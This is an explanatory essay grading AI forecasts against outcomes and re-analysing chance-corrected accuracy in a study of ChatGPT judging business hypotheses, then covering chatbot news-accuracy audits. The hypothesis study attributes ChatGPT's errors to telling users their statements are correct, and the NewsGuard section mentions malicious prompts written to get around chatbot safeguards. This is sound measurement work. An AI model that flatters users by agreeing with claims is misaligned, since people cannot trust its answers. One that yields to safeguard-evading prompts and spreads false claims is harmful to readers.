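Todd's "almost everyone" leaves out a group that did rather well. Around the start of 2025, a project called AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year. Half of the 421 who answered expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
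|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

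The FrontierMath score that overtook Todd's panel was almost exactly what these readers had predicted months earlier. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that companies advertised most. But they predicted barely half the actual revenue, and an outdated starting figure doesn't account for the miss. Epoch AI calculates that someone who knew the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

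The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was bolder still. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote it with colleagues, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Overall progress was slower than they predicted, but they had expected one of the fastest transformations in history.

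### Promises that failed

Sceptics point instead to forecasts that proved wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton now admits he was wrong about the jobs. Also in 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years. Driverless taxis did arrive, but years later and in far fewer places than forecast.

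The most disputed case dates from March 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) counts the 90% forecast as unfulfilled by September. Amodei said that autumn that it had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. But he hadn't limited the forecast to those companies in March, and "the code" most naturally means everyone's. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the forecast "False in the relevant sense", on the ground that counting lines is the wrong measure. Many lines of a program can take no skill to write, while a person still decides what the program should do and finds out why it fails. On the ordinary reading, Amodei was wrong about the date, though his defenders can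 fairly say that he was much less wrong about the direction than people who thought the idea absurd.

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that Musk has moved the date of his AI forecast. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no reply. Marcus also correctly forecast that by the end of 2025 no system would manage more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

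A reader who commented on *The case for AGI by 2030*, the article Todd was revisiting, gave a reason to expect such failures. Company heads need investors, so they have a strong motive to promise fast progress. The reader compared them to tobacco executives, whom nobody trusts on the safety of tobacco. This motive is a good reason to discount executives' predictions, but it doesn't apply to superforecasters, who had nothing to sell and guessed too low. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast perhaps fits that rule, but Musk's and Zimmer's promises about cars were off by far more.

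### An audit of a sceptic

Few people have checked sceptics' predictions as thoroughly as sceptics check Musk's. An exception is *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), in which the software engineer Dan Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a public-relations man whose newsletter and podcast have made him perhaps the most quoted critic of the AI industry. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour right or wrong ones. He then read or skimmed the posts it linked to, discarded untestable predictions, and found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything".

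Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024 he described Meta as a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more of his predictions. He thought it implausible that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, would sell for as much as $10 billion, and it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to burst by the end of June 2026.

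Zitron comes closer than any of the academic sceptics to saying that AI has stopped improving. He said in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu points out that together these imply almost no improvement since late 2023, though he allows that Zitron may have been speaking loosely and had admitted to limited improvement by mid-2026. Luu judges progress by what he can now get done rather than by benchmarks, and has called METR's chart of task lengths meaningless. He used AI to build a fast text-matching engine in minutes of his own time, for example, and thinks it would once have cost a seven-figure sum.

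The audit has weaknesses, some of which Luu states himself. He worked alone and expected to have made mistakes, and a reader had already shown him that one prediction he took to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He also left out a prediction that Zitron technically got right, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Luu excluded it because it was nearly certain to be true, and a standard scoring rule, the Brier score, gives almost no credit for such predictions. The rule squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so someone who was 99% sure loses 0.0001 of a point if right and 0.98 if wrong. The reasoning is sound, but Zitron didn't state probabilities, so Luu inferred them from how confident Zitron's wording was.

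Zitron's record is weak evidence about other sceptics. Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, complains that the press treats Zitron as the voice of scepticism when more careful critics are available. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* likewise calls for a better case that AI is a bubble. A bubble can form around good technology, as one did around the internet in the 1990s.

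### How the choice of forecasts tilts the result

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 five had come due. Only the prediction of an Olympiad medal had come true, and those by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman had failed. The 2022 tournament, which asked an organised panel about benchmark scores, suggests instead that progress over the same years was faster than forecast. Loud public predictions tend to be bold and to come from people with something to sell, and the boldest are the first to fail because they have the nearest dates.

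The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has categories for forecasts that proved false and forecasts that are still open, but none for forecasts that came true. Its first entry is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. Missed dates like this count against people who promise fast progress, but a reader who concluded in 1968 that computers would never play chess well would also have been wrong.

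Todd's method is biased in the opposite direction, though less obviously. When a number mostly rises, a forecast can be proved too low before its target date, but not too high. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro passed his December 2026 figure a year early, so he could count that miss immediately. His one forecast that looks too high, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, was still open when he wrote. His tally of two misses, both underestimates of progress, is therefore partly a result of scoring in October. The timing doesn't explain the size of the misses, since a score of 53% against a forecast of 23% would be a bad miss in any month.

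Graders can disagree about whether a forecast came true even after its date has passed. The AI Forecast Ledger scores Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a failure. But programming agents came into wide use that year, and Lifland and Kokotajlo note that one of them, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September. In a more extreme example from outside AI, admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say he was right 86% of the time, while Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%.

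Comparing results with forecasts measures progress only against what people expected. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, when the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected 320,000. Had they expected 1,000 tonnes, the machines would have beaten the forecast tenfold and still made almost no difference to emissions of nearly 40 billion tonnes a year. AI could likewise surprise everybody and remain unimportant, or transform a trade exactly when forecast. The large underestimates of AI progress are strong evidence against the claim that experts oversold AI and reality fell short. But they don't show how much AI changed over the decade, and the earliest of them come from the 2022 tournament, when GPT-3 was already two years old.

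### Right about the direction

The philosopher Dan Williams accepts the evidence of rapid progress but doubts the conclusions many of its proponents draw. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become far more capable than people at virtually every mental task, and transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams concedes that people who hold this view have forecast AI's abilities better than many of their critics. He cites the Olympiad medal and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

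Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic thinks that self-improvement may be slower than its prophets expect, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual. Such a sceptic doesn't describe current systems as fancy auto-complete, deny that they can do things they plainly do, claim that deep learning is about to "hit a wall" (a phrase from the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus), or assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. Williams says Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker think along these lines.

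The forecasting evidence is compatible with his view, because short-term accuracy has so far been a poor guide to who is right about the next fifteen years. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. Similarly, Epoch AI found that the AI Digest readers who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later.

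Williams also says that no sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that the other side may be right, and collective decisions should give this possibility heavy weight. His first argument is that extraordinary events are rare, and that the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history. This is a reasonable starting point, but similar caution may well have led superforecasters to give an Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance. Caution worked better in forecasts about the economy, where Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026.

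## Measuring chatbot answers against chance

The most basic standard for judging a test score is guessing, because anyone who answers a true/false quiz at random will get about half of it right. There are several ways to correct for guessing, and they can give very different results for the same answers. One of the most widely reported sceptical findings, that ChatGPT's accuracy on research hypotheses is only about 60% once corrected for guessing, depends on which correction is used. The one behind that figure was too small, and a proper correction makes the chatbot look much worse but its progress look faster.

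### Chance-adjusted accuracy and "better than chance"

The chance level is the score that guessing at random would earn on average. It is 50% on a true/false test and 25% when each question has four options. Chance-adjusted accuracy is the share of the distance from the chance level to a perfect score that a system covers. If A is the system's accuracy and c the chance level, the formula is:

(A − c) / (1 − c)

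A system that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This score also equals 1 − (1 − A)/(1 − c), which is one minus the ratio of the system's error rate to a guesser's.

"Better than chance" normally means something else. It expresses the gain over guessing as a share of the chance level:

(A − c) / c

The winner of the 2016 school science contest scored about 59% on four-option questions. Its chance-adjusted accuracy was (0.59 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.34/0.75, or 45%. Its raw score was (0.59 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.34/0.25, or 136%, better than chance. Both figures are correct, but they divide the same 34 points by different amounts and agree only when the chance score is 50%. "Better than chance" is hard to compare between tests, because a perfect score is 300% better than chance with four options but only 100% better on a true/false test.

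Random guessing is often too low a baseline. If c is instead set to 40.7%, the score of a plain keyword search, the contest winner covered only 31% of the distance from there to a perfect score.

### When "true" is usually the right answer

Suppose that 90 of 100 statements on a true/false test are true. Someone who answers "true" every time, without reading the statements, scores 90%. With c at 50%, that person's chance-adjusted accuracy is 80%. This score is inflated by the base rate, which is the share of items that have a given correct answer, in this case "true".

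Cohen's kappa corrects for the base rate. It has the same form as chance-adjusted accuracy, but in place of c it uses the agreement to expect from how often the system gives each answer and how often that answer is correct. Let p be the share of statements that are true and q the share that the system calls true. If its answers had nothing to do with the facts, they would still agree with them this often:

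e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kappa is then (A − e)/(1 − e). For the person who always writes "true", q is 1 and e is 0.9, the same as A, so kappa is 0.

Youden's J, a simpler measure, is accuracy on the true items plus accuracy on the false items, minus 1. The person in the example again gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. J doesn't change with the mix of true and false items, as long as the system's accuracy on each kind stays the same. Kappa does change with the mix, so kappas from two different tests may not be comparable.

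### ChatGPT and 719 business hypotheses

In *Unstable Intelligence*, published in autumn 2025, Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and three colleagues tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. Each hypothesis predicted a causal relationship that the article then tested. The team asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, using the same prompt ten times, and marked an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

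| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all hypotheses | 76.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses with all ten answers right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with all ten answers wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with a mixture of answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The last row is what remains after the two above it.

Cicek and colleagues wrote that adjusting for chance lowered the 2025 accuracy to "about 60% based on Cohen's Kappa", which they graded as barely a D. They found the improvement over the year statistically significant but small, and concluded that ChatGPT had become more articulate without becoming substantially more intelligent. They advised managers to use such tools for speed, have people check the reasoning, and ask important questions several times.

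The press release and news reports changed the finding. Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, said that ChatGPT was 60% better than random chance in both years. Against a 50% baseline, that figure is right for 2025, but the 2024 figure is (76.5 − 50)/50, or 53%. HealthDay (2026) presented the result as a warning to people who get medical information from chatbots, although the hypotheses came from business journals. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, reported that ChatGPT gave identical answers all ten times for only 73% of the statements, but 73% is the share it got right all ten times. It got another 13.9% wrong all ten times, so its answers were identical for 86.8% of the statements.

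Following the advice to ask again would not have exposed most of ChatGPT's errors in 2025, because about 70% of its wrong answers (13.9 points out of 20) were on hypotheses it got wrong every time. Inconsistency was the smaller problem and improved most, with the share of hypotheses that got mixed answers falling by a third in a year. This improvement doesn't show that the newer model knew more, since a program that printed "true" every time would be perfectly consistent.

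### Recalculating the 60%

Kappa depends on how many of the 719 hypotheses the original studies had supported. The article doesn't give that number, but its other figures limit what it could be. The calculation below is not in the article.

The 60% comes from using a 50% baseline in the simple formula, since (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 60%. Some statisticians use a variant of kappa that fixes expected agreement at one half, but it isn't Cohen's. A 50% baseline would suit a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, but this test can't have had equal numbers. If half the hypotheses had been unsupported, and ChatGPT got only 16.4% of those right, its overall accuracy would have been at most 50 + 8.2 = 58.2%.

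To reach 80%, it needed a much larger share of supported hypotheses. Call that share p. Even if ChatGPT got every supported hypothesis right, its accuracy would be p + 0.164(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.80 gives the smallest possible p:

p = (0.80 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.636 / 0.836 = 0.761

So the studies supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%.

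In 1,000 answers at that minimum, about 761 concern supported hypotheses, and all of those are right. The other 239 concern unsupported hypotheses, and 39 of those are right. ChatGPT therefore says "true" 961 times and "false" 39 times. The agreement expected by chance from those totals is 0.961 × 0.761 + 0.039 × 0.239 = 0.740, so kappa is (0.800 − 0.740)/(1 − 0.740) = 0.060/0.260, or about 0.23.

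If the studies supported more than the minimum, kappa is lower still:

| | 76.1% supported (the minimum) | 80% supported |
|---|---|---|
| Score for always answering "true" | 76.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini's accuracy on supported hypotheses | 100% | 95.9% |
| Share of answers that were "true" | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Agreement expected from the totals | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, 2025 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
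| Youden's J, 2025 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Cohen's kappa, 2024 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Cohen's kappa for 2025 was therefore at most about 0.23, not 0.60. GPT-5 mini scored at most four percentage points higher than it would have by marking every hypothesis as supported. If the studies supported more than 80% of the hypotheses, marking them all as supported would have scored higher than GPT-5 mini. GPT-3.5's score of 76.5% was at most 0.4 percentage points above what that method would have scored.

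The sceptics were therefore more right than they realised about how well ChatGPT did this task, but it is less clear what the task shows about ChatGPT.

### Whether ChatGPT should have said "true" less often

Cicek and colleagues attribute the low score on unsupported hypotheses to a strong tendency to tell users that their statements are correct. That may be right, but a good forecaster with little information would produce the same pattern. If four out of five published hypotheses are supported, and the wording of a hypothesis doesn't indicate whether it is one of them, the most accurate strategy is to answer "true" every time, even though this scores 0% on the unsupported hypotheses.

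To tell flattery from sensible guessing, a tester could ask for a probability instead of a verdict, or also ask about the reverse of each hypothesis. A program that agrees with everything would accept both that emotional advertising raises people's intention to buy and that such advertising lowers it. A program guessing from the base rate should reject the reversed version, since published studies seldom find the opposite of what they predicted.

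A hypothesis alone is often not enough to predict whether a study will support it, because the result also depends on the sample size, how the researchers measured the outcome, and luck. ChatGPT was given no information about any of these. No formal reply to the study seems to have appeared, but a reader commenting on SciTechDaily's account raised a related doubt, hoping that the hypotheses had verifiable answers, because much that everyone agrees on later proves false. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a supported hypothesis may be false and an unsupported one true. They add that classroom exercises with known answers produced similar error rates, and that informal trials with more repetitions and with other chatbots gave the same general picture, but they don't report figures for any of these.

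Published hypotheses are usually supported, but researchers' good judgement is not the main reason. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but selective publication is the more obvious explanation for much of the gap.

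Business research has the same problem. *Questionable research practices among researchers in the most research-productive management programs* (Kepes, Keener and colleagues, 2022) compared dissertations with the journal articles later based on them. Researchers tended to leave unsupported hypotheses out of the articles. Other unsupported hypotheses became supported after researchers changed the sample or control variables, and researchers seemed to have written many new hypotheses after seeing the results. These practices were more common in the most prestigious journals. In another study of management research, described in Adweek's *New Management Research Shows Management Research is Somewhat Flaky*, dissertations started with 82 supported hypotheses for every 100 unsupported, so 45% were supported.

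Language models learn from the published literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the difference between how often the literature presents hypotheses as successful and how often they hold up. One estimate is that about 36% of psychology findings replicate, so if the literature presented 92% of hypotheses as successful, the gap would be 0.56. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a related pattern in the hypotheses that AI systems propose. These rarely predict that one thing has no effect on another, even when the systems can search the web for earlier research.

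A chatbot that tends to answer "true" therefore scores well on published hypotheses but would score poorly on sets where fewer hypotheses are supported. Suppose GPT-5 mini got every supported hypothesis right and 16.4% of the unsupported ones, as in the first column above. On a set with the registered reports' 44% base rate, its accuracy would be 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.164, or 53%. Its raw score would drop by 27 points without any change in its ability, while J would stay at 0.16.

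The base rate may also explain a result that Cicek and colleagues attributed to weak reasoning. Out of ten attempts, ChatGPT averaged 9.29 correct answers on mediation hypotheses (A affects B by way of C), 8.17 on simple effects, and 7.35 on moderation hypotheses (the effect of A on B depends on C). They concluded that it does well on straightforward causal chains but poorly on conditions. But if ChatGPT answers "true" to nearly everything, its score on each type mostly reflects how many hypotheses of that type the studies supported, and the article doesn't report those shares. They also found that the two models tended to succeed and fail on the same hypotheses, with a correlation of 0.77, and took this as a sign that the reasoning had hardly changed. Two programs that nearly always answered "true" would also fail on the same hypotheses, however well or badly they reasoned.

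Some independent evidence supports the difficulty with conditions. *The AI interviewer* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, playing the participants in 154 psychology studies, reproduced 76% of the simple effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions are also harder to establish with human participants because they usually need much larger samples, so some of the original interaction findings may have been flukes.

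### How well people predict the same kinds of result

Cicek and colleagues didn't ask any marketing professors to judge the 719 hypotheses, so nobody knows what a good score would be, although a grade of D implies that someone could have earned an A.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) directly compares language models with human experts on BrainBench, a test built from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item pairs an original abstract with a version in which the result has been changed, for instance from "increases" to "decreases", and the task is to pick the original. Exactly one of the two versions is right, so agreeing with everything doesn't help and the correct baseline is 50%.

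Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The neuroscientists' accuracy rose only to 66.2% on answers from those in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item. Adjusted for chance, the models scored 63% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the neuroscientists 27%. The models' raw score is close to GPT-5 mini's 80% on the business hypotheses, but it reflects far more knowledge. The neuroscientists' unadjusted score would be a D under Cicek's grading.

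BrainBench's unusual scoring method limits the comparison with chatbots. Luo and colleagues measured how predictable each of two texts was to a model and counted the more predictable one as its choice, rather than asking it a question. A model might do well at this because the edited sentences read oddly. But scores dropped a lot when the models were given only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. Versions of the models trained for conversation did slightly worse than the originals, so a chatbot's answers may understate what the underlying model has learned.

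The best-known work on social science, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, uses simulated people. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects. They had GPT-4 answer many times as if it were a participant, and compared its average answers under the different conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

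A correlation measures whether predictions put effects in the right order and proportion, not whether their absolute size is right, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who discussed the version published in *Nature* in 2026, notes that GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real size of the effects. He also points out that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the human forecasts contained information that GPT-4's lacked.

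The choice of model greatly affected how well chatbots predicted the results of one large behavioural experiment. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation between forecasts and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. This was only one study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, and its effects may have been unusually easy or hard to predict. Still, Cicek's team started with GPT-3.5 in 2024, when GPT-4 had been available for more than a year.

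Accuracy figures are much harder to use without a base rate. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments, with weaker results on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. That 78% could be impressive or close to worthless, depending on how often the most common outcome occurred.

### Newer models and harder predictions

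Language models look less capable when they have to predict results in the laboratory sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 405 questions that domain experts wrote from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, while others asked for a number or a free-form answer, so there isn't a single chance level, but the models can be compared with human experts. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%.

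The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. This difference matters more than average accuracy to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip, because forecasts that are right a fifth of the time are still useful if the laboratory can tell which ones to trust. On BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, perhaps because Luo and colleagues measured it from the models' internal probabilities instead of asking the models how confident they were. Sehwag and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have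 since overtaken.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. To try to balance improvements and declines, they had AI systems propose 288 changes to programs that learn from data, asking for half to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. The forecasting model received the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 76% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 69%. Many proposals had the opposite of the intended effect, so the split was probably not exactly even, but always answering "better" would still have scored far below 82%.

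The size of a change was harder to predict. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.49), and every model underestimated large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in social science. Performance also varied a great deal by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Again, there was no human comparison, so it is hard to say whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

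The best evidence that newer models predict study results better comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models without web access forecast effect sizes from plans that researchers had registered before running their experiments, and compared the forecasts with results that became public after the models' training data ended. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The most recent part, which allows a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, has 862 questions from 21 papers.

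For numerical forecasts, the equivalent of guessing is a naive rule, such as predicting the average effect found in the other papers. Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations so that different outcomes are comparable. On the recent sample, the rule's mean squared error was 0.0348, compared with 0.0299 for GPT-5.1 and 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra. The equivalent of chance-adjusted accuracy is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than the rule's, which is 14% for GPT-5.1 and 39% for GPT-6 Astra.

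Even a perfect forecaster would miss the published results slightly, because every study's sample differs a little from the population. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this sampling error, the same calculation gives 24% for GPT-5.1 and 55% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of this large improvement is between GPT-5.1 and all the newer models, which differ little from one another. A few papers with large errors also strongly affect the averages. Vivalt finds that more capable models tend to forecast better, but the differences are not always statistically significant.

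### What one year of scores can show about progress

Cicek and colleagues called a gain of 3.5 points marginal, and on the raw scores it was. ChatGPT's kappa rose from 0.07–0.13 to 0.16–0.23, depending on the share of supported hypotheses, so it roughly doubled but remained very low. Correcting properly for chance therefore lowers the estimate of ChatGPT's ability at this task and raises the estimate of how fast it was improving.

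The doubling deserves little weight. At least 76% of the 719 hypotheses were supported, so at most 172 were unsupported, and the rise in accuracy on those from 13.6% to 16.4% amounts to about five hypotheses. GPT-5 mini may also have benefited because its training data probably included some of the articles. But if it had simply remembered their findings, it should have recognised many more of the unsupported hypotheses.

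Both models also lagged behind the best AI systems of their years. Washington State University describes both as free versions. GPT-3.5 was an old model by mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini was a smaller version of OpenAI's main model. The comparison is fair for the many people who use whatever the free service offers, but it doesn't show how much the best systems improved.

A test like this may also be unable to show much progress. If the wording of a hypothesis contains little information about the result, even a perfect reasoner can't do much better than answering "true" every time, and the best possible score might be 85% rather than 100%. Testing human experts would help to estimate that limit. If marketing professors also scored about 80%, ChatGPT's flat scores would reflect the limits of the task, whereas if they scored 95%, ChatGPT's lower scores would need another explanation.

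Metaculus, a forecasting organisation, runs a repeated contest that does include people, though its questions are about future events instead of research findings. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with a team of professional human forecasters, where a score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. The programs scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Someone who compared only those two dates, which are close to the ones in Cicek's study, would have reported that AI was falling further behind.

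By spring 2026 the score was −1.25, and that summer it was −0.26, too close to 0 to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. Some of the change in the score is noise, because the questions and the programs change each season. Still, the programs clearly lost three of the four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and roughly tied in both 2026 contests.

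## Error rates of chatbots on news, health and factual questions

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, such as how many people died in an earthquake or whether a headache is serious. Most of the audits that critics cite use questions of this kind. Unlike the true/false test that Cicek's team ran, these questions have no fixed list of options to guess from, so there is no chance level to subtract. A reader can judge an error rate of 20% only by comparing it with the error rate of a search engine, a person or last year's chatbot on the same kind of questions.

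Few auditors compare chatbots with earlier ones, which is the only way to measure progress. Most of the well-known figures come from a single round of testing, which can show that chatbots are unreliable but not whether their reliability is changing.

### News answers marked by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest of these audits with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. In each prompt, they asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists marked 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own.

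They found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of the answers, though only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The most common fault was poor sourcing, found in 31% of answers, which meant giving no source or citing one that didn't support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of this, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue would have been about 34%. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

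Some mistakes were basic. One Copilot answer to a Dutch broadcaster named Francis as the current Pope and also gave 21 April as the date of his death. Answers to questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" were harder to mark. Sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. The journalists also worked for organisations that fear losing their audience to chatbots, and they didn't apply the same five criteria to search results or their own bulletins.

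The best evidence on progress is a smaller comparison within the study. The BBC marked 362 answers from the same four chatbots in December 2024 and 237 in the new round. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size. The questions and definitions also changed slightly between the rounds.

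The comparison puts the chatbots at a disadvantage, because the BBC used paid versions of three of them in the first round and free versions in the second. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't become more accurate, but ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, so its result is weak evidence about newer models. Overall, answer quality improved over six months, and accuracy may have improved too.

### Answering more questions, rightly and wrongly

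NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots repeatedly since 2024. For each audit, it picks ten false claims that are spreading online. It puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious prompt written to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). The chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to answer.

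NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of answers that debunked the false claim must have risen from 51% to 65%. Critics cite the increase in repeated false claims as evidence that chatbots have got worse, but the chatbots were also giving more right answers.

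A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change in a chatbot's knowledge. Suppose a chatbot is asked 100 questions, declines 30, gets 56 right and gets 14 wrong. Its developer then makes it answer every question, and half of its 30 new answers are right. It now has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones. A critic can cite the doubling of its errors, and an enthusiast the rise of more than a quarter in its right answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 80% to 71%.

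Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, both versions score 42. If a wrong answer loses three points, as it might for medical advice, the cautious version scores 14 and the talkative one −16.

NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a third set of figures, from a month before the second August audit. In the table, the debunk rates for the two Augusts and the bottom row are calculated from NewsGuard's numbers.

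| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| Debunks as a share of answers given | 74% | 79% | 65% |

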